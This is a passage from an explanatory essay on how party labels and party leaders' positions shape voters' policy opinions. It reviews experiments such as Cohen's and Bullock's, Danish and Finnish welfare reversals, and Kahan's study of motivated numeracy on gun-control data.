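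In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, Cohen ruled out the possibility that these students just didn't care how generous a welfare plan was. Without party labels, they preferred the generous plan to the strict one (4.75 against 3.31). But they preferred a strict plan described as backed by Democrats (5.00) to a generous one described as backed by Republicans (3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare were swayed as easily as the rest.

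The party labels may also have changed what students compared the plan with. A liberal who reads that Democrats want to pay $250 a month may assume that Republicans want to pay even less, and support $250 as the kinder choice. So in a third experiment, 31 conservatives saw both plans side by side. Without labels, they preferred the strict plan (4.71 against 3.00). When told that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the strict one, they preferred the generous plan (5.00 against 3.57).

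### What the students thought had moved them

After rating the plan, students rated how much several factors had contributed to their opinion, again from 1 to 7. In the first experiment they gave 5.9 to their own philosophy of government, 5.7 to the details of the proposal, and only 3.3 to "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes". The word "typical" may have made the last item sound insulting, so Cohen dropped it from later experiments, and the results were much the same. Cohen also ran a version with 29 liberals in which the report gave only the percentages, with no quotations, and students sealed their anonymous answers in an envelope. They still denied that the party had much influence on their opinions.

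If students had noticed the label's effect, those who saw a label should have rated their party's position higher than those who didn't. They did so in all four comparisons, by about half a point each time, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Cohen concluded that people are blind to their group's influence. The groups may have been too small to detect a real difference, so the students may have had some inkling of the label's effect. If so, they badly underestimated it, since the label had reversed their preferences.

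Participants readily saw the influence of party on other people. In the fourth experiment, liberal students rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.4 on their own opinion, 5.2 on the average Democrat at their school, and 5.6 on the average Republican.

In one experiment, 49 liberal students read about a program that would guarantee job training and work to people on welfare, and half of them also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. The students then wrote a signed editorial that they thought would go to a policy institute on campus. Among those who weren't told the parties' positions, 76 percent wrote in favor of the program, while 71 percent of those who were told wrote against it.

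The two groups seem to have imagined different programs. Students who saw no label tended to describe a program that would help poor people support themselves. Those who saw the label more often described one that would push people into menial jobs, and 54 percent of their editorials portrayed it as harsh on balance, compared with 16 percent in the other group. They also wrote less about personal responsibility and more about the need for direct relief. They remembered as many details of the report and listed as many thoughts about it as the other group, so they were still thinking about the policy.

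This makes the denials easier to understand. A student who believes that a program forces people into menial work really is objecting to a detail of the program, but doesn't realize they inferred this detail from knowing who opposed it.

### Shortcut or loyalty

There are two main explanations for why party labels change people's minds. The first is that a label is a shortcut, or "heuristic". Most people know little about the rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, but they know roughly which party shares their aims. If that party has studied a bill and supports it, these people would probably like the bill too, so relying on the label is a form of the reasonable trust described earlier.

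According to the second account, people want to agree with their own side, so they interpret the policy and the arguments in ways that let them. Chong and Mullinix, in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, quote a 1960 version of this account, in which identifying with a party raises a "perceptual screen" that lets through what is favorable to the party. Partisans may interpret data on gun control in a similar way.

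The accounts differ on what should happen when people get more information. If a label is a substitute for knowledge, it should have less effect on people who have read what a bill does. If the label works through loyalty, extra facts should make little difference, because a lack of facts isn't why people follow it. Loyalty should also make people resist good arguments once they know that their leader rejects the conclusion.

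That last prediction can be written as a small equation. Score opinions so that a higher number means closer agreement with the leader, and let

opinion = *a* + *b*·*L* + *m*·*M* + *d*·*L*·*M*

Here *L* is 1 if the person has just read the leader's position and 0 otherwise, and *M* is 1 if the person has read an argument against that position. The leader's influence, *b*, is positive and the argument's influence, *m*, is negative. If people treat the two as separate pieces of information, *d* is zero. If loyalty makes them discount the argument, *d* is positive and cancels part of *m*.

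Suppose someone who has read neither the leader's position nor the argument would be at 4, reading the leader's position adds 0.5, and reading the argument subtracts 0.3. Someone who reads both should end up at 4.2 if *d* is zero, but stays at 4.5 if loyalty blocks the argument completely.

Cohen's results seem to count against the shortcut account, because students who knew a lot about welfare followed the party label as much as other students did, and students don't seem to have used it to avoid thinking. But a person can think hard and still treat a party's judgment as good evidence, especially about an invented plan whose side effects nobody can look up.

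Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that each party was more persuasive when it backed the plan people wouldn't expect of it, a result that even favors the shortcut account. Suppose a conservative student thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. The student believes Republicans in Congress would back 90 percent of good strict plans and 60 percent of bad ones, but only 30 percent of good lavish plans and 5 percent of bad ones. Learning that Republicans back a strict plan should raise the student's confidence that it is good from 50 to 60 percent. For a lavish plan, the same news should raise it to 86 percent, because Republicans would rarely back a bad one.

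Later experiments found the same pattern. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2022) held leaders' messages about immigration fixed and found that leaders persuaded people when the message was unexpected and the source seemed reliable. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024) found that people took unexpected support from the opposing party as a sign that a policy was good. A theory based on dislike of the other party would instead predict that people take such support as a sign that their own side has given too much away.

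### Sixteen paragraphs about Medicaid

The political scientist John Bullock gave people far more to read than Cohen had. In the first of two experiments, 2,473 American adults read a 16-paragraph news article about a state Medicaid bill, ten paragraphs of which described the policy. One version of the bill loosened the eligibility rules for nearly 100,000 recipients, abolished their small payments for doctor's visits and added services such as dental care. The other tightened the rules and cut services. Some readers learned nothing about the parties. Others learned that 80 of 89 House Democrats had voted for the bill and 62 of 69 Republicans against it, or the reverse.

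Bullock's online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reports the results as percentages of the scale. Moving one step on a five-point scale, which has four steps, counts as 25 percent. Across this experiment and a second with 3,713 adults, switching from the expansion to the cuts moved opinions by 21 to 28 percent of the scale, while reversing the party labels moved them by 9 to 11 percent. People still took in the details of the policy when it carried a party label, which is consistent with Cohen.

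The appendix also converts earlier experiments to the same scale. Here are some of them, alongside Bullock's own.

| What people judged | Participants | Effect of changing the policy or facts | Effect of changing the party label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare plans (Cohen) | 28 to 79 students per study | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Medicaid bills (Bullock) | 2,473 and 3,713 adults | 21–28% | 9–11% |
| Military intervention in South Korea | 4,019 adults | 5–12% | 12–22% |
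| A candidate in a short news story | 1,126 adults | 4% or 28%, depending on the issue | 17% or 27%, depending on the issue |
| A single candidate's voting record | Students | 23% | 3% |
| Two competing candidates' voting records | Students | 1–2% | 10% |

The table doesn't show whether party generally matters more than policy, because the two effects depend on how far apart the policies are and how prominent the label is, and researchers choose both. Cohen admits that liberals might well have rejected a Democratic plan to abolish all welfare.

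Still, the difference between Cohen's results and Bullock's needs explaining, because the party labels were almost equally lopsided in both studies and Cohen's two plans were extremely far apart. One likely reason is the amount of policy detail, which took up one or two paragraphs in Cohen's reports. The participants probably mattered too, since only 4 to 17 percent of the students Cohen surveyed were conservative enough to qualify and 7 to 38 percent were liberal enough. Strong partisans have the most reason both to trust their party and to be loyal to it.

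### A president on both sides

Donald Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could therefore truthfully tell some people that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he supported.

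The people who followed Trump most readily included those who knew little about politics, which fits the shortcut account, and strong Republicans, which fits the loyalty account. The second finding isn't decisive, because strong Republicans may simply trust Trump's judgment more. Self-described conservatives were also among the readiest to follow. At least some of them seem to use "conservative" to name a side more than a set of policies. That would also help explain why self-described conservatives and liberals can agree about corporate regulation while placing themselves on opposite sides of the issue.

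An experiment about a Republican president can't show whether Democrats respond differently. A 2019 meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found that liberals and conservatives were similarly receptive, but critics challenged it. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*, a preprint, later took up the question and reached a similar conclusion.

Party labels influence opinion more on some issues than on others. Chong and Mullinix (2019) find that parties have a strong influence when a policy is unfamiliar or its ideological direction is unclear. The influence shrinks when people learn or can work out the policy's consequences, and on many issues voters in both parties respond to the substance at least as much as to the sponsor. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* uses two interviews with the same people and finds that labels were less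 likely to move them on issues they had already called important, particularly when the party was going against its usual ideology.

These findings suggest that a party could change its supporters' minds much more easily about bank audits than about abortion. Cohen expected this too, and named abortion and capital punishment as issues whose moral meaning is too settled for a group's position to change many minds. But abortion is one of the main puzzles about clustering, so experiments on obscure policies provide only limited evidence about why opinions on abortion go with opinions on taxes.

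### Arguments against one's own leader

The most direct test of whether loyalty makes people resist arguments is Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. They used 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues, including the death penalty, the estate tax and tariffs on Chinese imports. Before giving an opinion on an issue, each person saw their party leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. These are the four combinations of *L* and *M* in the equation.

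Halber's MIT article *Study* describes a question about waterboarding suspected terrorists, a practice Trump supported. Some Republicans read a paragraph that cited a 2014 Senate report to argue that such methods rarely produce reliable intelligence, and added that America is better than that.

The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well on people who had just read that their leader disagreed as on people who hadn't. In the equation, *b* was often larger than *m*, and the researchers found no evidence that *d* differed from zero. The pattern held across issues and demographic groups.

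Rand told Halber that before the experiment he had shared the common view that partisans think whatever their leader tells them to. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that these held up under several further checks.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand conclude that people treat a leader's position as useful information and weigh it against other information. Their data are good evidence against the version of the loyalty account in which knowing the leader's position closes people's minds to the other side. But the data don't rule out a milder version, in which someone moves toward Trump's position purely out of loyalty and can still be swayed by a good argument. That person's answers would look the same as those of someone who treats Trump's opinion as evidence. Survey answers can also express support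 for a leader without reflecting belief, which would add to *b* without affecting *d*.

The researchers also note that the leaders' positions came without the justifications that partisan media usually supply. A Republican who had spent a week hearing television hosts defend waterboarding might be harder to sway than one who had read one sentence saying Trump approved of it.

### More facts or harder thinking

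The shortcut account is usually taken to predict that party labels matter less to people who know more about a policy and to people who think harder about it. These effects are hard to separate in ordinary surveys because people who enjoy thinking about politics also tend to know more about it. In their two experiments, Tappin and McKay separated them by giving some people factual details about the policy and encouraging others to think harder. Only the details weakened the effect of the label.

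This is roughly what one would expect if people lack facts more than effort. Thinking harder about a one-sentence question on auditing the Federal Reserve doesn't tell anyone what an audit would involve. Cohen's students were paying close attention, but they too would have had little reason to drop their party's judgment. The result doesn't quite fit with Macy's prediction game, in which people who had to think of a reason for a party's position were less influenced by it. But that game also offered a prize for accuracy, so it may have changed more than how hard they thought.

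The finding about details isn't conclusive evidence for the shortcut account. *Policy over party*, a NOMIS Foundation report, notes the researchers' caveat that some people may read policy details for clues about what their social group would think. A Democrat who learns that a bill would cut Medicaid hardly needs to be told which party wrote it, so the label's measured effect shrinks even though that person is still following the group. The effect of information also varied by issue.

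Information does not always weaken a leader's influence either. In a national experiment on a policy that went against the leader's expected position, people who got substantially more detail were not much less likely to follow their leader, regardless of party.

### Seventy real news articles

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers wrote the text. This is a weakness because real news reports often include more information about a policy and mention the parties more subtly. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, sampled 70 articles on political proposals from a large pool of real news and prepared two versions of each, one with its references to party positions and one without. An earlier conference outline of the design, *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, describes randomly selecting Associated Press articles and editing them to hide the parties. The published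 experiments used representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans.

The party references had mostly modest effects on people's opinions. Random sampling makes this result valuable. A researcher who writes one article about one bill learns only about that case, and may well have chosen the article and bill because they seemed likely to produce an effect. An average over 70 articles comes much closer to the effect of the party references people see when they read the news.

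This is still an estimate of how much the party labels in one article add. An attentive reader can probably guess which party wants to cut taxes even without the names, and many readers will already have heard about the proposal.

### Why the estimates differ

An experiment can greatly understate the influence of party labels if many people already know the parties' positions. Suppose that learning a party's position moves its supporters by one point, but 70 percent of them learned it months ago. Their opinions have already moved, so seeing the label in the experiment has no further effect on them. Only the other 30 percent can respond, so the experiment will show an average effect of 0.3 points. Political scientists call this pretreatment. Because of it, an experiment on a famous issue may find almost no effect even if parties have shaped nearly everyone's view.

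Invented policies solve the problem because nobody has heard of them, but they also remove other information people would normally have, such as what a neighbor said about the plan or how a similar one worked in another state. Cohen's estimates are therefore probably too high for real policies, while estimates from well-known policies are probably too low to capture the total influence of parties. *Partisan cueing and preferences for fiscal integration in the European Union* (2025) tested joint European debt, a real issue that most voters know little about. In five countries, people's preferences changed in response to the positions of both their own party and opposing parties. Cohen couldn't separate the two effects because the reports always gave both parties' positions, so students may have been backing away from the other party as much as following their own.

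The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Bullock compared people who saw opposite labels, but many other experiments compare people who saw a label with people who saw none. If the two labels shift opinion equally in opposite directions, the first comparison will give an effect twice as large as the second, even though each label has the same influence in both.

The estimated effect of party cues also depends on when researchers measure it. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, asked 773 American adults about five real issues in January 2021, including foreign aid, government pensions and a sales tax on online purchases. For each issue, a random half saw the opposing positions of Trump and Barack Obama. Seeing them moved respondents about half a point toward their own side's leader on a seven-point scale. Three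 days later, about half of this effect remained.

To check whether people were repeating their earlier answers from memory, Tappin and Hewitt had some participants read the leaders' positions in the first survey but give no opinion until the second. The effect lasted at least as well among them, so they had apparently learned something about the issues, or at least about who stood where. In other research that Tappin and Hewitt cite, newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their initial effect for up to a month. The effect of labels may therefore fade faster than the effect of arguments, but the two experiments covered different issues and lengths of time. Tappin and Hewitt chose their five issues because earlier work had found fairly large label effects on them, so the half-point effect is probably larger than it would be on a typical issue.

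### One label and a lifetime in a party

Even a perfect estimate of a party label's effect wouldn't show how much a person's own party matters. Coppock (2025) makes this point in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, a critical review of the book *The Power of Partisanship*. Coppock reanalyzed the book's experiments and agrees that they show people supporting a policy more when their own party backs it and less when the other party does. But the book used the experiments as evidence of how growing partisan hostility affects politics and everyday life, and Coppock argues that they can't show this.

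A label experiment changes one fact about a policy while each person's party stays the same. It doesn't measure the effect of being a Republican, which is the difference between a person's opinions as a Republican and the opinions the same person would have held as a Democrat. Those two lives would differ in their friends, their news and several decades of campaigns.

A rough calculation shows how much clustering this could produce. Suppose people's opinions on two unrelated policies start out uncorrelated with party or each other, and then everyone learns where the leaders stand on both. If each party moves half a point in its own direction, as in Tappin and Hewitt's first survey, a one-point gap opens between the parties on each policy. If opinions within each party have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of two points, each opinion will correlate with party at about 0.24.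 The two opinions will correlate with each other at only about 0.06 (0.24 × 0.24), and less than that after three days.

Cohen's labels would produce a much stronger pattern. They left liberals and conservatives about 2.6 points apart on average, with a standard deviation of roughly one point within each group. If two unrelated policies had labels that strong, opinions on them would correlate at about 0.63. The answers Cullen collected online on issues like the minimum wage and policing correlated at around 0.4, which is between that figure and the weaker one.

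A single ordinary label is therefore far too weak to produce the clustering found in surveys. Hundreds of labels over many years might produce it, if their effects add up faster than they fade. Part of the gap could also come from shared values, or from people who leave a party over one issue and then absorb its rivals' views on others. An experiment lasting a few minutes cannot reproduce years of party influence, so cases where a real party changed its position, as two Danish parties did on welfare, are especially useful.

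## Danish parties that reversed their welfare policies

Zaller's 1992 book gives the fullest account of how voters come to adopt their party's position. In this account, few people have a finished opinion on something like unemployment benefit. They have a loose collection of reasons for and against, which Zaller calls considerations. To acquire one, a person must first receive a message, meaning hear and understand it, and then accept it. People who follow politics receive far more messages. People reject messages that clash with their values or party, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. When an interviewer asks for an opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

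If two parties each put out ten messages about a proposal, an attentive supporter of the first party might hear eight from each side and accept seven of the first party's and one of the second's. If this person answers based on the first accepted message that comes to mind, the answer will match the party line seven times in eight. An inattentive supporter who hears two messages from each side and accepts one of each is equally likely to give either answer. So when leaders disagree, attentive partisans move apart while inattentive ones stay in the middle. When leaders agree, attentive people on both sides should be the most likely to share the leaders' view. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both American parties backed the war, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives both tended to support it. By 1970, many liberal leaders had turned against it, and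 so had attentive liberals.

A party's messages usually fit its ideology, so a supporter who agrees with them may be following the party or may share the ideology. When a party reverses its position, researchers have a way to tell the two apart.

### Which came first, the politician or the policy

Voters' opinions on a prominent issue often come to match their choice of candidate more closely during a campaign. In 2000, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and people's views of the idea came to predict their vote better. Researchers had usually explained such patterns by "priming", in which a campaign makes voters think about an issue, leading them to choose the candidate who agrees with them.

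Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reanalyzed four supposed cases of priming using repeated interviews with the same people. In the Social Security case, early supporters of the plan to invest Social Security funds should have moved toward Bush if priming was at work, while early Bush supporters should have moved toward the plan if voters follow politicians. Lenz found little sign of priming. People learned during the campaign where the candidates stood, and many then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. In the book *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz extends the argument to more cases and finds that voters judge politicians much more on their performance, such as their handling of the economy, than on their policies.

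According to *Issue Priming Revisited* (2017), these analyses largely left out people who didn't name a major-party candidate in one or more interviews. This omission matters because an issue is most likely to sway voters who are still undecided. Tesler (2015) argues in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* that both processes occur. When an issue gets a lot of attention, people with weakly held opinions tend to change them, while people with settled opinions start judging politicians by them. Pro-life Democrats who left their party over abortion fit the second description.

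### Two reversals in seven months

In early 2010, the Liberals and the Conservatives governed Denmark with the support of the Danish People's Party. Unemployed Danes could draw benefits for up to four years, and the government had repeatedly denied planning to cut them. On May 25, the government agreed with the Danish People's Party to halve the period to two years as part of a deal on public finances. Ministers had also said repeatedly that they had no plans to change a popular early-retirement scheme. On January 1, 2011, the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing it in a New Year's speech.

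Researchers usually learn of a reversal too late to find out what voters thought before it. The political scientist Rune Slothuus guessed that the financial crisis would push parties to propose welfare cuts, so he surveyed people in advance about a range of possible cuts. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard 2021) used five rounds of interviews with the same people. The interviews before and after the first reversal were less than two months apart.

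*When parties change their position, voters follow*, an Aarhus BSS article from the researchers' university, reports average support on a scale from 0 to 1. Support for shorter unemployment benefits rose from 0.57 to 0.71 among voters of the Liberals and the Danish People's Party. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among Liberal voters. On each issue, the change was about 15 points relative to similar people whose party had not changed its position. This effect is larger than that of reversing the party labels in Bullock's Medicaid experiments.

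*Politiske partier som opinionsledere* (Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev, 2012), an earlier Danish-language analysis of the same events, reports the percentage of each party's voters who agreed with the cuts.

| Party people supported in early 2010 | Shorter unemployment benefits, April → June 2010 | Limiting or abolishing early retirement, before → after the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 52 → 70 | 62 → 83 |
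| Conservatives | 66 → 80 | 74 → 85 |
| Both together | 57 → 74 | 67 → 84 |

The Conservatives had often said they would like to restrict or abolish early retirement, so the speech was more of a reversal for the Liberals, whose voters moved almost twice as far. (Conservative voters also had less room to move.)

The table shows that the parties did more than strengthen existing support, although more than half of these voters already favored the cuts. In April 2010, 43 of every 100 voters for the two parties did not favor shorter benefits, and by June at least 17 of those 43 had come to favor them. On early retirement, at least 17 of 33 changed their view. Some of them had been undecided, but Slothuus and Bisgaard report that the parties also turned opponents into supporters. The researchers grouped people by the party they chose at the start, so the increase can't come from dissenters leaving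 and sympathizers arriving.

Hardly any Social Democratic or left-wing voters favored shorter benefits before or after the change. On early retirement they moved away from the government, and their support for cuts fell from 34 percent in June 2010 to 24 percent a year later. The Social Liberals had already wanted to abolish the scheme, and their voters' opinions did not change. This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts when leaders divide. The model also implies that attentive supporters should move more than inattentive ones, but Slothuus and Bisgaard found few and small differences among supporters of the same party. News coverage was so heavy that the message may have reached nearly everyone. Those who stayed in the panel also knew somewhat more about politics than average, which may have made the overall change look larger than it was in the whole country.

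Voters still held their new opinions at the final interviews in November 2011, almost a year and a half after the first reversal. The effect in Tappin and Hewitt's experiment faded much faster, probably because their participants saw a label once, while Danish voters kept hearing their party defend its new position.

Even so, one reversal creates only a little clustering, as a single party label does. Parties would need to make many such changes, or stronger ones, to produce the correlations found among American opinions.

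### The crisis and the party's reasons

The general debate about public finances probably had some effect on Danes' views of welfare cuts, apart from their parties' positions. Danish People's Party voters, for instance, warmed to early-retirement cuts gradually throughout 2010. But the economic crisis had begun in 2008, and government voters' views on unemployment benefits didn't move between February and April 2010. They jumped within weeks of the reversal, while the views of left-wing voters, who faced the same crisis, stayed the same. Slothuus and colleagues concede that the crisis may have made government supporters readier to accept cuts. The effects of the crisis and of party messages are also hard to separate. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, found that party messages shape how supporters see the economy, so someone who concluded that the country could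 no longer afford the scheme may have gotten that idea from the prime minister.

An earlier reversal is a better test because it happened before the crisis and involved a party on the other side of politics. In the campaign for the February 2005 election, the Social Democrats promised to improve the early-retirement scheme. They lost, and in April their new leader, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, said that access to it should be restricted. The party, which had defended the scheme as help for worn-out workers, now argued that an aging population would make it unaffordable without reform.

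The national election survey happened to be in progress, so Slothuus (2010), in *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*, could compare people interviewed before and after the change. Agreement that Denmark would eventually have to abolish the scheme rose from 34 to 47 percent among Social Democratic voters and from 46 to 49 percent among everyone else.

The survey also asked whether Denmark could afford its welfare state in the long run. About a third of Social Democratic voters thought it couldn't, both before and after the change, so the party's new argument didn't alter this belief. Slothuus used this belief and people's attachment to the party to estimate how likely a typical Social Democratic voter was to support abolition.

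| Social Democratic voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to the party, thought welfare unaffordable | 42% | 76% |
| Attached to the party, thought welfare affordable | 26% | 41% |
| Not attached, thought welfare unaffordable | 53% | 65% |
| Not attached, thought welfare affordable | 36% | 29% |

Opinions changed most among people who felt attached to the party and already believed its new argument. Slothuus concludes that even loyal supporters don't follow the party uncritically. The estimates are rough because some groups contained only a few dozen people and different people were interviewed before and after the reversal. They still count against a simple version of elite cueing in which supporters adopt whatever position their party announces.

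The Danish reversals also don't fit a simple account in which voters learn from the parties' arguments. Everyone in Denmark could hear Thorning-Schmidt's argument and Løkke Rasmussen's speech, yet both had little effect on people who voted for other parties. Since they mostly persuaded people who had voted for the speaker's party, their content alone doesn't explain the effect.

Following a party's reversal need not be irrational, since a party's unexpected support for a policy can be good evidence to voters who trust the party. A left-wing voter who suspects that the government always wanted to cut welfare would learn much less from the same speech. Slothuus told Aarhus BSS that he thinks voters follow parties because the parties inform them, not blindly. The Danish data fit that view, but they would look much the same if supporters had changed their opinions out of loyalty and adopted the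 party's reasons afterward.

In Norway, a public debate seems to have mattered more than a party's reversal. The Center Party had campaigned for a national ban on street begging, and the government proposed one in January 2015. Critics objected that the bill would also punish people who gave beggars shelter or food. After two weeks of heavy debate, the Center Party withdrew its support. Nordø (2021), in *Do Voters Follow?*, found that support for a ban fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale among Center Party voters. But it also fell by 7 points among voters of the two governing parties, which still backed the ban, and by 10 points among voters of the parties that had always opposed it.

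Without those comparison groups, the fall among Center Party voters would have looked like another case of voters following their party. Only 71 people in the sample had voted for the party, so an extra effect of up to about 9 points remains possible. An effect as large as the 15 points in Denmark is unlikely.

### When the party opposes its voters' pay

Most Danes who changed their minds about unemployment benefits in 2010 had jobs, so they could support the cut without expecting to lose money. Researchers found a harder case in a 2018 pay dispute. Public employees' unions demanded higher pay and threatened a large strike, and the association of Danish municipalities responded by announcing a lockout of 250,000 workers. One day later, on a date fixed in advance, the association's chairmanship passed from a Liberal mayor to a Social Democratic one, so researchers could truthfully attribute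 the employers' position to either party.

For *Party over Pocketbook?* (2021), Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed 1,628 public employees during the dispute. Almost half expected to be personally involved in a strike or lockout, and 76 percent were following the negotiations closely. The survey asked about the lockout, pay, paid lunch breaks and teachers' hours. One group read the questions without a party label, another read that the Social Democrats backed the employers, and a third read that the Liberals did.

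On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete support for the unions, Social Democratic voters averaged 0.80 without a party label, 0.72 when their own party backed the employers, and 0.84 when the Liberals did. Liberal voters moved less, from 0.70 without a label to 0.66 when their own party backed the employers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was about as large among people who expected the dispute to affect their own finances.

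An average of 0.72 is still firmly on the unions' side, so Slothuus and Bisgaard looked at who had moved. When the label was Liberal, 32 percent of Social Democratic voters took the most extreme or nearly the most extreme pro-union position on everything, compared with only 9 percent when the label was Social Democratic. Their party got them to ask for less, but hardly anyone crossed the midpoint to side with the employers against their own pay raise.

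### Popular and unpopular reforms in Finland

In December 2020, Finland's center-left government passed two reforms within days of each other. One extended compulsory schooling from 16 to 18, which most of its voters wanted. The other phased out the "retirement tube", which let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related unemployment benefits until they retired. More than 70 percent of the government's voters had opposed this, and before the 2019 election the leaders of almost every party in parliament had promised not to do it.

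*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, 2025) compared the same people's answers in September 2020 and February 2021. Support for ending the retirement tube rose by 13 percent of the scale among government voters and 4 percent among opposition voters. Support for longer schooling rose by 9 percent among government voters and didn't change among opposition voters. Left-wing and right-wing supporters of the government moved by similar amounts. So did employed people aged 55 to 63, who stood to lose from ending the retirement tube. Unlike the Danish public employees, they would lose money only if they were later laid off.

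The opposition voters are an imperfect comparison group, because one of the main opposition parties also wanted to end the early retirement scheme. The second survey also stated that parliament had approved the reforms, so some people may have accepted a decision already made, although that wouldn't explain why government voters' opinions changed so much more.

Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2023) also analysed the same survey in *Putting partisan influence into political context* and found that the effect of party attachment depended on how popular the reform had been. On the retirement tube, strongly attached government voters moved by 0.45 points on a four-point scale and weakly attached ones by 0.21. On schooling, the weakly attached moved more, by 0.41 points compared with 0.21 for the strongly attached.

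Zaller's model plausibly explains both results. The government parties had long supported longer schooling, so their strongest supporters had probably received and accepted that message years earlier. The new law was news to less attached voters. Ending the retirement tube was news to almost everyone, so the main obstacle was accepting it, which was easier for people who felt close to the party.

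The survey asked about attachment to a party only after the reforms had passed. A voter angry about the retirement reform might have said in February that they no longer felt close to their party, and would then count as weakly attached. That could produce the first result even if attachment had no influence on anyone's opinion. The schooling result is harder to explain this way.

The Finnish analyses also left out people who changed party between the two interviews, and some voters do leave a party that breaks a promise. In 1998, a Danish Social Democratic government restricted early retirement, although many voters thought it had promised not to, and its support in the polls dropped. Few Finns seem to have reacted this way by February 2021. Only 30 people in the survey had moved from a government party to an opposition party for any reason, while 111 government voters had gone from opposing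 the end of the retirement tube to supporting it.

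## Gun control, skin cream and the reading of evidence

Danish and Finnish voters followed their parties on what the government should pay for. Other political disputes depend partly on facts, such as whether a ban on carrying handguns reduces crime. A good study of such a ban could show people that their side has been wrong. If evidence regularly corrected people's factual beliefs, their opinions would gradually cluster less by party. Kahan's explanation, identity-protective cognition, implies that evidence often won't correct those beliefs, because people interpret it in ways that keep them in good standing with their group.

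### Why a false belief can be cheap

Rough numbers can illustrate Kahan's argument. Suppose a teacher in a town where nearly everyone owns a gun wrongly believes that banning concealed handguns would raise crime. If a better law would be worth $100,000 to the teacher, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of bringing it about, being right is worth one cent. The teacher could easily lose more than that by speaking up for the ban.

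Kahan and colleagues call reasoning that protects such a belief "expressively rational", because the teacher has little practical use for the belief except to express loyalty. They don't think people reason this way deliberately. Finding a reason to dismiss a statistical study takes some skill, so they expected the gap between the two sides to be widest among people who are good with numbers.

The argument has a gap, because friends can only punish opinions they hear. The teacher could accept the evidence privately and say nothing at parties. Kahan and colleagues partly answer this by saying that people have an emotional stake in belonging as well as a material one, but the emotional stake is harder to measure than a lost job. The argument also assumes that views on guns already mark group membership. An accident of the kind Macy produced in the laboratory, or an alliance between groups,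 could have given them that meaning. Identity protection therefore explains why a package of opinions survives contrary evidence better than it explains why the package formed.

### Four numbers

To test the idea, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. Everyone took a short test of numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. The average score was 3.7 out of 9. Each person then read about one experiment and its results. For some, it was a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. For others, it was a comparison between cities that had recently banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't. One version of the results looked like this:

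| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

People then had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely than cities without one to have a decrease in crime or to have an increase.

Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row and see that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in just 75, so the ban seems to have failed. But crime also rose in most of the cities without a ban. Others look down the first column and see that crime rose in more than twice as many cities with a ban as without. But the table also contains more than twice as many cities with a ban, 298 against 128. The right method is to work out how often crime rose in each group:

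With a ban: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8%

Without a ban: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6%

Crime rose less often in the cities with a ban, so these numbers are evidence for the ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For the opposite version, they swapped the headings "Crime rose" and "Crime fell" but kept the numbers, which made the ban look harmful. The two skin-cream versions used the same four numbers to show how many people's rashes got better or worse. The arithmetic was therefore equally hard in all four versions, which differed only in what the answer meant.

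### Who got it right

Overall, 59 percent of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. On the skin cream problem, even the more numerate half of the sample was right only 48 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 75 percent only among people who answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, roughly the top tenth. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well.

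On the gun ban, the top tenth in numeracy were right only 57 percent of the time, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether they liked the answer. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more likely a person with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the gun-ban data correctly than a person with three. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with the margin of error in brackets.

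| | Numbers showed the ban cut crime | Numbers showed the ban raised crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | +3 (±16) | +21 (±16) |

Skill helped people a lot when the right answer suited their politics and much less when it didn't, so the two sides were further apart among the more skilled. Among people with three correct answers, those who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't. Among people with seven, the gap was 45 points.

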